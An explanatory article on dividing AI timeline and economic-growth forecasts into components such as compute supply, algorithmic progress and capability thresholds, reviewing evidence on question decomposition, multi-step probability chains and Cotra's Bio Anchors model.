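# Dividing an AI forecast into components and assigning each to specialists

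## What a modular AI forecast is

In a modular AI forecast, the forecaster divides a hard question about artificial intelligence into smaller questions, called components, and combines the estimates for each by a stated rule. The hard question might be when AI systems will be able to do most paid work, or how fast the world economy will grow once they can. The forecaster may assign each component to a panel, a group of specialists responsible for that component alone. Someone who instead answers the hard question in a single step, by naming a year or a growth rate, makes a direct forecast.

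The usual division has four components. Compute supply is the computing power developers will have each year to train and run AI systems. Algorithmic progress is the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. The capability threshold is the level of ability whose arrival is being forecast, and forecasters often express it as an amount of computing power thought sufficient to produce that ability. Economic effects are the changes in output, wages and employment that follow once AI reaches the threshold. The first three components together give a date for reaching it. A linking variable is a quantity that one component produces and another takes as input.

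### Who would estimate each component

Forecasting compute supply seems suited to people who study chip factories, electricity supply and corporate investment. Some of the evidence is in company accounts. Josh You, writing in November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Whether such a trend can last depends on power plants, chip production and investors' patience, which a machine-learning researcher may know little about.

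Machine-learning researchers are the natural specialists for algorithmic progress. They can compare published models from different years, or run experiments that remove one innovation at a time and measure the loss. However, the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that efficiency gains are hard to forecast when they come from unpublished techniques that companies own.

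It is not obvious which specialists should estimate the capability threshold. Some forecasters tie it to the computing capacity of the human brain, which would call for neuroscientists, although Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of that capacity differ by orders of magnitude depending on what one measures. Others extrapolate from tests of current systems, which would call for people who build such tests. A forecast about the automation of office work presumably needs someone who knows what that work involves.

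Economic effects go to economists, but the boundary with the previous component needs care. Computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists typically forecast when the economy will change. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. Both may be right, because firms may take years to adopt the technology. A forecast divided by discipline can easily leave no one responsible for forecasting that adoption period.

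### Two meanings of "modular"

"Modular" can mean that a model's equations fall into parts that a modeler can inspect or replace separately, or that different people estimate different parts of a forecast.

A detailed proposal in climate economics combines the two. The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the damage done by one additional ton of carbon dioxide. A United States government working group had estimated it by running three complete models, each with its own treatment of climate and damages, and pooling the results. The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) objected that many of the differences between the models came from uncoordinated choices by their developers, so the spread of the pooled results did not properly represent scientific uncertainty. It recommended a single framework with four modules: population, output and emissions; climate; damages;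 and discounting, which converts future losses into present values. Experts could then evaluate the parts within their own discipline, and each module's inputs and outputs would be visible.

Many well-known AI forecasting models have separable parts but only partly assign those parts to specialists. In both Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model (2020) and the model of AI and economic growth in *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), one author or team assembled the parts and chose the default numbers. Specialists contribute to such models mainly through their publications, which is a weaker form of participation than it may seem. For example, a published estimate of how easily one kind of labor substitutes for another describes past economies, and the modeler decides that it will still hold when AI does much of the work.

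If a model built by one team forecasts well, its success is evidence for the equations and the team's judgment, but only weak evidence that separate panels would have done as well. A single team also has an advantage over panels because the same people see every component and can notice when two assumptions conflict.

### Physical compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithmic progress is the reduction over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since a base year. If today's methods need a tenth of the compute that the base year's methods needed for the same result, a training run of 10^25 FLOP today amounts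 to 10^26 FLOP of effective compute.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early calculation of this kind. They counted the operations that later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Up to 2018 the efficiency gain was 25-fold, while the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. This figure estimates how much more compute the models of 2012 would have needed to reach the results of 2018 through enlargement alone. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, since it applies a gain measured on one image task to the whole frontier of AI.

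*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that effective compute therefore has to be defined relative to a reference model and a measure of performance. A panel told only to "estimate algorithmic progress" could defend very different figures, depending on the reference model it chose. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) considered a series of increasingly large language models that all share one modern design. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, an older type of network, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, which means zero growth.

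Researchers also disagree about what the term should include. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), counts better training data as well as better algorithms, and suspects that data may account for most of the gain. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed and finds about 1.6-fold. These figures differ partly because they use different definitions, so averaging them would combine estimates of two different quantities.

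### From growth rates to a date

Once the terms are fixed, the arithmetic is short. Suppose physical compute grows by a factor *c* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor *a*. Effective compute then grows by *c* × *a* each year, and after *t* years it equals today's level multiplied by (*c* × *a*)^*t*. The threshold arrives when that quantity equals the effective compute thought necessary. Dividing both sides by today's level and taking logarithms gives:

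**years to threshold = log(threshold / today's effective compute) / log(yearly growth factor)**

The yearly growth factor is *c* × *a*, and the logarithms can use any base. The formula holds for constant growth. If growth varies, the forecaster adds the logarithm of each year's factor until the total reaches the logarithm of the gap.

In an example with invented numbers, the threshold is a million times today's effective compute, and each year physical compute grows by a factor of 4 and algorithms improve by a factor of 2.5. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 4 × 2.5 = 10 a year. A million is 10⁶, so reaching the threshold takes 6 years. If algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.25 a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 5, and the wait is 6 / log₁₀(5), or about 8.6 years. Halving one component's yearly factor therefore delays the date by about 2.6 years.

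Raising the threshold a thousand-fold in the same example lengthens the wait by only 3 years in the fast case and 4.3 years in the slow one, because the wait depends on the threshold's logarithm. An error in a growth rate scales the entire wait, so it throws the forecast off by more years when the threshold is farther away.

The invented growth rates are close to ones forecasters actually use. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to about 10 times a year. They warn that the uncertainties in these factors compound when multiplied. Ho's interval for algorithmic progress shows how much uncertainty can affect a forecast. With the invented million-fold gap and physical compute growing 4 times a year, the wait is 2.6 years if algorithmic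 progress is 50 times a year and 6.6 years if it is 2 times a year. Gundlach's lower figure gives 7.4 years.

Their calculation also shows why panels must agree on units. Investment growth is measured in dollars, and each dollar buys more computation every year. If a finance panel reports spending and nobody applies the hardware factor, the forecast understates physical compute by a third in the first year and by more each year after.

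### Two claims to test

The case for panels depends on the claim that specialists who each estimate the part they know best will together be more accurate than anyone who estimates the whole. This claim is plausible but not established. The National Academies defended their modules on grounds of transparency, consistency and scientific basis, and did not test whether modular forecasts matched later events better than direct ones. Expertise may also do less than expected to settle disagreements about AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, people in the field with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing.

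The opposing claim is that separate estimates miss interactions. The same committee named this as the main risk of its own proposal, since climate damage can reduce output and so change the emissions that another module has already projected. In the AI formula, multiplying *c* by *a* is safe only if *a* would be the same whatever happened to *c*. There is reason to doubt this, because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and models algorithmic progress as depending only on experimental compute and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

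The benefit of a better algorithm can also depend on the scale of training. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with training compute, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress appears only when developers train larger models. The conventional model sets capability equal to *A* × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the extreme case by replacing this with min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up.

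Even within the algorithms component, gains measured one at a time do not simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of innovations separately, and the product of the individual gains was 21.7-fold, but combining the same innovations in one model produced a 7.9-fold gain.

How much this matters for forecasts is uncertain. The experiments used very small models, and Ho objects that the paper's larger figures depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing, and might find ones that need less compute if that growth stopped. There is also feedback from a later component to an earlier one, because more capable AI can speed up research on algorithms, which would bring the threshold closer.

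In the invented example, if growth in physical compute slows from 4 times a year to 2 and the algorithms panel's estimate stays at 2.5, the wait rises from 6 years to 8.6. But if scarcer compute also slows algorithmic progress, say to 1.6 times a year, the wait is nearly 12 years. The combined date would then be more than three years too early, even if both panels were right about the world they had in mind. To prevent this, the algorithms panel would have to supply conditional forecasts, which estimate one quantity on the assumption that another takes a stated value. It would give one figure for a world where compute quadruples each year and another for a world where it doubles.

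## Deciding whether to split the question

Dividing a question is worthwhile only if the combined estimate is likely to be more accurate than a direct forecast. Researchers have tested this since the 1970s, mostly by asking people for quantities they could not look up. Division greatly improved some answers and made others much worse. In nearly all of these experiments the same person estimated every part, so they did not test assigning parts to specialists.

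### Experiments on dividing a quantity

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities from 280 people recruited through advertisements in a university newspaper. They randomly assigned participants either to estimate each quantity directly or to estimate several parts of it, in which case the product of the parts was their answer.

The measure of accuracy was the error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value or the reverse, whichever is larger. A perfect answer has a ratio of 1, and an answer ten times too high or too low has a ratio of 10.

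MacGregor and Armstrong expected splitting a question to help when the quantity was both uncertain and extreme, which they defined as seven or more digits. People tend to guess too low when the true value is very large, and splitting the question can replace the large number with smaller, more familiar ones. The table gives the average error ratio (a geometric mean) for each quantity.

| Quantity | True value | Direct | Divided |
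|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
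| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| World wheat harvest, bushels per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Division reduced the error on five of the six extreme quantities. Dividing one error ratio by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as roughly 20-fold, but their figure of 19.78 is the median difference between the two ratios. Only the gains on land area, car accidents and wheat were individually statistically significant. The median error rose on the four quantities that were not extreme, where division improved only the estimate for the coin.

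Dividing the question helped most with estimating the number of car accidents. The true figure was 24.1 million a year, but the middle half of the direct answers lay between about 100,000 and 1.5 million. Division cut the average error ratio from 93 to 1.9. (The quartiles in the paper imply that the second figure should be at least 2.7, but the improvement is huge either way.) The people who answered directly agreed with one another more closely than the people who divided the question. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend keeping the direct approach in such cases, but close agreement may only mean that forecasters share a mistake, and here the rule would have rejected division on the question where it helped most.

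Division failed worst on the question about Argentine immigrants, where the average error ratio rose from 4.9 to 47. At least three quarters of the people who divided this question guessed too high. Their answers to each part varied as much as the direct answers to the whole, and their errors in the parts were not independent, so multiplying the answers compounded the errors. Dividing the question also introduced a very large number, the US population, into an estimate of a small one. The median participant misjudged that population by a factor of two, so most of the error must have come from the other parts. The question about bank failures, where division nearly doubled the error, also used the US population.

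Two earlier studies fit the same pattern. MacGregor and Armstrong reanalyzed data from Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) and from MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), and found that dividing the question improved estimates of all nine extreme, uncertain quantities. It lowered the median error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 on the six quantities from the 1988 study and from 18.0 to 5.7 on the three from the 1975 study. For ordinary quantities, division raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3 on five from the 1988 study but lowered it from 5.4 to 2.3 on the only one from the 1975 study. MacGregor and Armstrong add that Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) found division more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits.

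Language models have a similar bias. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 529 estimation questions to 15 models. Every model guessed too high on small quantities and too low on large ones, switching at around two million. Splitting a question might help such models for the same reason it helped people, though the bias alone does not prove that it would.

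All of these questions had known answers, but a forecaster has to estimate something that has not happened yet. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, came closer to that task with statistical forecasts of 12 yearly series, on subjects such as airline accidents and personal computer sales. They expected division to help if they knew enough to split a series into components that each responded to consistent pressures, and could forecast those components fairly accurately. Division cut the typical error by more than half on the nine series that met these conditions at least partly, and made little difference on the other three.

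### Three conditions, applied to AI

MacGregor and Armstrong set out three conditions under which division should help:

- The target is hard to estimate directly.
- The parts are easier to estimate than the whole.
- Errors in the parts do not have a strong positive correlation. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

Well-informed people disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do most paid work, so the date is hard to estimate. But it is not an extreme number in the sense used in the experiments, because most people have some feeling for the difference between 10 years and 50. Dividing the question into compute, algorithms and a capability threshold introduces numbers such as 10^26, which people have no feeling for. In that respect, the question is more like the one about Argentine immigrants than the one about car accidents. The comparison is imperfect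 because forecasters can look up estimates of the compute used in past training runs, and MacGregor and Armstrong point out that in practice one would insert any value that is already known.

Some parts of the date are easier to forecast than the whole, and others may not be. Physical compute has a long record, but nobody has yet observed the threshold, the amount of compute at which AI can do most paid work. However, a forecaster has to compare the uncertainties in the same unit before giving up on a component. If the threshold is uncertain by four orders of magnitude in each direction and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the two ends of that range are eight years apart. The threshold is then easier than the whole question for someone whose direct forecast spans 30 years, but harder for someone whose direct forecast spans five.

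Correlated errors are probably the most serious problem for arrival dates. If investment in AI stops growing, the compute panel and the algorithms panel may both have forecast too much progress, and multiplying their estimates compounds the error. Conditional forecasts would reduce the problem.

The effect of AI on economic growth is a harder case. No economy has yet had AI that can do most of its work, so the target is very uncertain. Investment and wages have long statistical records, but there are none for how easily AI could replace people in the last few human tasks or how quickly firms would adopt such a system. Errors in these parts may well run in the same direction, because someone who expects too much of AI is likely to expect too much adoption and investment too. If three factors are each 20% too high, their product is 73% too high.

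By these conditions, splitting the question makes more sense for an arrival date than for growth, and more still for a narrower target such as the compute available for training in 2030. Forecasters can check the parts of that narrower question as Armstrong and colleagues suggest, by fitting a method to early years of data and seeing how well it predicts later years. They cannot do this for a threshold that AI has not reached.

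### Dividing a probability by scenario

Many AI questions ask for a probability and not a quantity. One way to divide a probability is to pick a related event, estimate the answer with and without it, and average the two answers by how likely the event is:

**P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)**

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 60% chance that training compute will keep quadrupling each year until 2030. The forecaster thinks AI has a 50% chance of reaching the threshold by 2032 if compute grows that fast and a 20% chance otherwise. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 38%.

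In *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) tested this method on graduate business students with 32 general knowledge questions. In two experiments, the divided probabilities were more accurate than the direct ones. They also changed less when the students answered the questionnaire again. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced random error.

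Splitting the question would reduce random error because the forecast becomes a weighted average of conditional probabilities, whose errors partly cancel. If two conditional probabilities are each typically off by 10 percentage points, independently, and the two scenarios are equally likely, the average is typically off by only about 7. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived a general expression for this error from the properties of the parts, using a mathematical model rather than an experiment. Averaging does not reduce a bias that affects both scenarios. For example, someone too optimistic about AI in general will probably be too optimistic whether or not compute keeps quadrupling.

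How people feel about splitting a question is a poor guide to whether it works. MacGregor and Armstrong report that participants in *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) found the parts easier to estimate than the whole. In MacGregor and Armstrong's own study, participants were less confident when they split a question. They expected 33% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, while people who answered directly expected 39%. The actual figures were 9% for those who split the question and 11% for those who answered directly, so both groups were badly overconfident and splitting did not produce more answers that close to the truth.

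### Recent tests with AI forecasters

There has long been little evidence on whether splitting the question improves real forecasts. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found only a few comparisons of divided forecasts with those of a control group. They wrote that many proposals for dividing forecasts rested on an act of faith, or on the advantage of leaving a record of the reasoning. Recent tests mostly use AI forecasters, which can answer hundreds of questions quickly.

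These tests measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports the test most like a set of separate panels. For each of 500 questions about late 2025, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions. GPT-5 researched and answered them, and Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecast after seeing those answers. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the divided version scored better in 94.4% of random resamplings of the data. The gain came from better calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time. The forecasts became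 slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

This result is encouraging but inconclusive. Gemini 3 Pro read the subanswers and used its own judgment, whereas a modular forecast combines its components by a stated rule. The same model answered all the subquestions, so there were no specialists. The divided version also drew on more research, some of it two days newer. A reader of *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, an earlier version of the forum post, objected more generally that asking people to divide a forecast makes them think for longer, and that the extra thought may be what helps.

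Some evidence suggests that extra effort can improve a forecast without splitting the question. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5.1 forecaster ten times on each question and averaged the answers, which lowered the Brier score by 6.6%, close to the 6.4% improvement that Bosse and colleagues found. The models and questions differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but a fair test of splitting should give the direct forecaster as much time and research as the specialists get.

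Yuan and colleagues mainly studied contradictions between forecasts. A forecaster that answers related questions separately can give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least five points than of winning by at least one. They trained a second model to reconcile such answers using the reasoning behind them, and the Brier score fell by 9.3%. When they gave the model the probabilities without the reasoning, the score fell by only 2.7%. This suggests that panels should pass on their reasoning as well as their probabilities.

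An earlier paper, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024 with 100 questions. Prompts to split the event into parts, split the time period, or work through a rough calculation had no significant effect. In a second study, forecasts got significantly worse when a prompt asked models to name two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and then settle on a final figure. This method resembles the one that worked for the business students, except that the models chose the final number themselves instead of calculating it. The models tested are well behind current ones and had no search tools, so the results may have little bearing on today's forecasting systems.

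*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a system that does calculate the final number. An AI agent first derives a base probability from a quantitative model, such as one based on a stock's past movements. It then lists factors that the model leaves out, and merges or discards those with the same cause to avoid counting one piece of news twice. Finally, it multiplies the odds by a figure for each remaining factor. With GPT-5.4 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the system had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.134 for an ordinary search agent. The system also directs the agent's searches and runs code, so only part of the improvement can be attributed to dividing the question.

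### Long chains of required steps

Forecasters can also divide a probability into steps that must all happen, and multiply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this in an entry for an essay contest. They asked whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and be in use on a large scale, by 2043. They gave each of ten steps a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

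| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delay prompted by AI itself does not derail it | 90% |
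| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The contest's judges had given probabilities of roughly 10% to 45%.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, but in practice small errors accumulate. If each of ten steps truly has a 90% chance and a cautious forecaster says 80%, the product is 11% instead of 35%. Halving the chance of failure at every step in the table, so that 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 95%, raises the answer from 0.4% to 12%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities will almost inevitably give low odds.

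Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the general error the multiple-stage fallacy. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* reports that Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

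Yudkowsky's main explanation, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had gone well. A candidate who has already won several primaries is evidently stronger than the forecaster first thought. People may also list steps that turn out to be avoidable, or avoid probabilities as high as 98% even when they are justified. Still, Silver's forecast is one case chosen after the event, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, so it illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is.

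Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these objections. They reply that their steps are general enough to cover different routes to the technology, and that each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. Without that assumption, they would have given the growth of chip production a probability well below 46%. They also argue that success makes some dangers worse, because rapid AI progress would provoke regulation and perhaps war.

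The reply is reasonable in principle, but it is hard to tell whether 46% is high enough. Running costs and chip production both depend on how much computation human-level AI needs, and the estimate of that amount spans eight orders of magnitude. If costs have fallen below $25 an hour, the amount is probably near the low end, and the world would need far fewer chips.

The last five steps, which together imply a 62% chance of derailment, raise a similar difficulty. If the first five steps have all happened by 2043, the technology already exists at scale, so a war could matter only by preventing one of them. A forecaster who had already allowed for war when estimating chip production would therefore count it twice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that some steps might fit better in a different order, but expect this to matter more for their 2100 forecast than for their 2043 one.

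Specialist panels could make the problem worse. Experts on chip factories, asked about production by 2043, would naturally give the lower, unconditional figure for the world they expect unless someone told them to assume cheap human-level AI. Little research has tested whether chains of steps give probabilities that are too low on average. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* proposes a trial in which four forecasters would make 70 forecasts, some divided and some direct, in less than six hours.

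### A checklist

1. Ask for a direct forecast with a range before anyone sees the proposed components. If the range is already narrow, there is little reason to divide.
2. Convert the uncertainty in each component into the units of the final answer. A component whose range is as wide as the direct one is not making the question easier. Where past data exist, test the component on years held back from the forecaster.
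3. Look for large or unfamiliar numbers that the division brings in. Someone should be able to look them up or measure them.
4. Name an event that would make two components wrong in the same direction, such as a collapse in investment. If one comes to mind quickly, merge those components or ask for conditional forecasts.
5. In a chain of steps, remove any step that the outcome could bypass, and have forecasters describe the world in which the earlier steps succeeded before they give a number. Recalculate with the doubt at each step halved. If the answer changes from negligible to substantial, do not rely on the product alone.
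6. Give the direct forecasters as much time and research as all the component forecasters together, and keep both forecasts so that events can decide between them.

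## Dividing an arrival date into compute, algorithms and a capability threshold

The best-known attempt to divide an AI arrival date is Bio Anchors, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Later forecasting models build on its structure. Cotra asked when a developer could afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model", a single AI system whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation the training would need with the methods of 2020, and how much computation someone could buy in each later year, allowing for better methods.

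### How Bio Anchors works

The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so Cotra used it to estimate the training requirement. The central formula, which Cotra sets out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), is:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

*F* is the computation the model performs in one subjective second, the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in a second. Cotra estimated the brain's computation at about 10^15 FLOP per second and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much.

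*P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. Existing networks perform roughly 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they run, and a model working at human speed might run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. Cotra estimated about 3 × 10^14 parameters from these ranges, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. *K* × *P*^α is the number of training examples. If α is 0.8, Cotra's central value, a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

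*H* is the effective horizon length, roughly the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, but learning to build a company might not give any for years. Cotra called the horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, the other terms come to about 10^30 FLOP, and the forecaster multiplies this by the horizon in seconds.

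Cotra divided the horizon into three ranges and added three estimates based on other facts about biology. The table gives the weight Cotra assigned to each of these six anchors and its median requirement, taken from Epoch AI's summary of the report.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs by age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
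| Short horizon | A brain-like network gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | The model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback takes between 12 days and 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all our ancestors' nervous systems performed | 10^41 | 10% |
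| None of these | The requirement is higher still | – | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the smallest sufficient amount of computation. The evolution figure is the product of about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, 10^21 animals alive at a time, and 10^4 FLOP per second for each animal. This assumes that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm.

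Each anchor is a wide probability distribution, and Cotra lowered the probability at the low end of each. AlphaStar, a game-playing system trained with about 10^23 FLOP, had cost only around $1 million. If that much computation were enough for a transformative model, some company would presumably have built one already. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and discounted those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

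The second half of the calculation has three inputs:

- **Algorithmic progress.** The requirement halves every two to three years. Hernandez and Brown had found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition, but Cotra expected slower progress on a less well-defined task.
- **Hardware price.** The cost of a given amount of computation halves every 2.5 years, and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
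- **Willingness to spend.** The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The figure then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP.

Only the training requirement was a probability distribution. Hardware price and spending each followed a single curve, and algorithmic progress followed one curve for each anchor. Cotra set a separate limit on algorithmic progress for each anchor, so algorithmic progress and the training requirement were not entirely separate even in the original model.

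A simplified calculation for 2040, ignoring the limits, shows how the pieces combine. By then spending has risen from $1 billion to about $180 billion. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and now buys 256 times as much, so the largest affordable training run is about 5 × 10^30 FLOP. If the requirement has halved every 2.5 years as well, that run is worth about 10^33 FLOP with 2020 methods. This exceeds the median requirement for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, roughly equals it for the genome anchor, and falls short for the other three. The probability for the year is a weighted sum over the anchors:

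**P(affordable by year t) = sum of [weight of anchor × P(its requirement ≤ effective compute affordable in year t)]**

About half of the genome anchor's distribution lies below 10^33 FLOP, so the anchor, which has a 10% weight, contributes about 5 percentage points. Cotra's full calculation, as Epoch AI reports it, gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. The total cannot exceed 90%, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was high enough.

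In the simplified calculation, effective compute grows about 2.5 times a year, so the nine orders of magnitude between a horizon of one second and one of 32 years take about 23 years to cover. Once spending hits its ceiling and grows only with GDP, at the 3% a year Cotra assumed, they take about 35 years.

Cotra spent most of her time on the training requirement and relatively little on the other three inputs, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. That was a sensible use of one person's time, since the requirement distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. But she used a single curve for each of the other inputs, so the published range of dates left out any uncertainty about them. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates that Hernandez and Brown's estimate of algorithmic progress could vary about tenfold depending on the level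 of accuracy chosen for the comparison. A low accuracy target makes progress look slow, because early designs can reach it with a modest increase in compute.

Alexander tested how sensitive the result was by putting more weight on the lifetime anchor, cutting the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, slowing economic growth and the fall in hardware prices, and speeding up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of these changes brought the date forward while others pushed it back, so the result is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. A harder test would use only changes that move the date in the same direction.

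### The dispute over the threshold

Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows enough about brains or future AI to estimate how much computation transformative AI requires. In a fictional dialogue from December 2021, which Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, he compared computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that chips and brains use energy very differently. He argued that they probably use computation very differently too, in ways we understand less well.

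Yudkowsky's precedent was Hans Moravec, an AI researcher who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010. Moravec projected the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. His hardware forecast was very accurate, and computers reached the projected level in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. One explanation is that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a brain-sized program but left out the far larger amount needed to train it, which Cotra included. Yudkowsky thought the mistake was more basic, and that Moravec never had grounds for equating the brain's computation with a computer's.

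Alexander illustrates the worry with an imaginary Victorian who wants to know when people will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the Victorian calculates when ships will be as big as the Moon. If ship length doubles every 18 years, that will happen in 2052. Alexander admits to adjusting the numbers to get that year, but the example shows that someone can measure a trend accurately and still compare it with an irrelevant threshold.

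This objection applies to specialist panels as well as to Cotra. A neuroscientist may be able to narrow the estimate of the brain's computation, which one of Cotra's colleagues put at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. That would not settle the horizon length, which is more uncertain and isn't a fact about the brain. Machine-learning researchers knew more about training, but none had trained a system of the kind in question.

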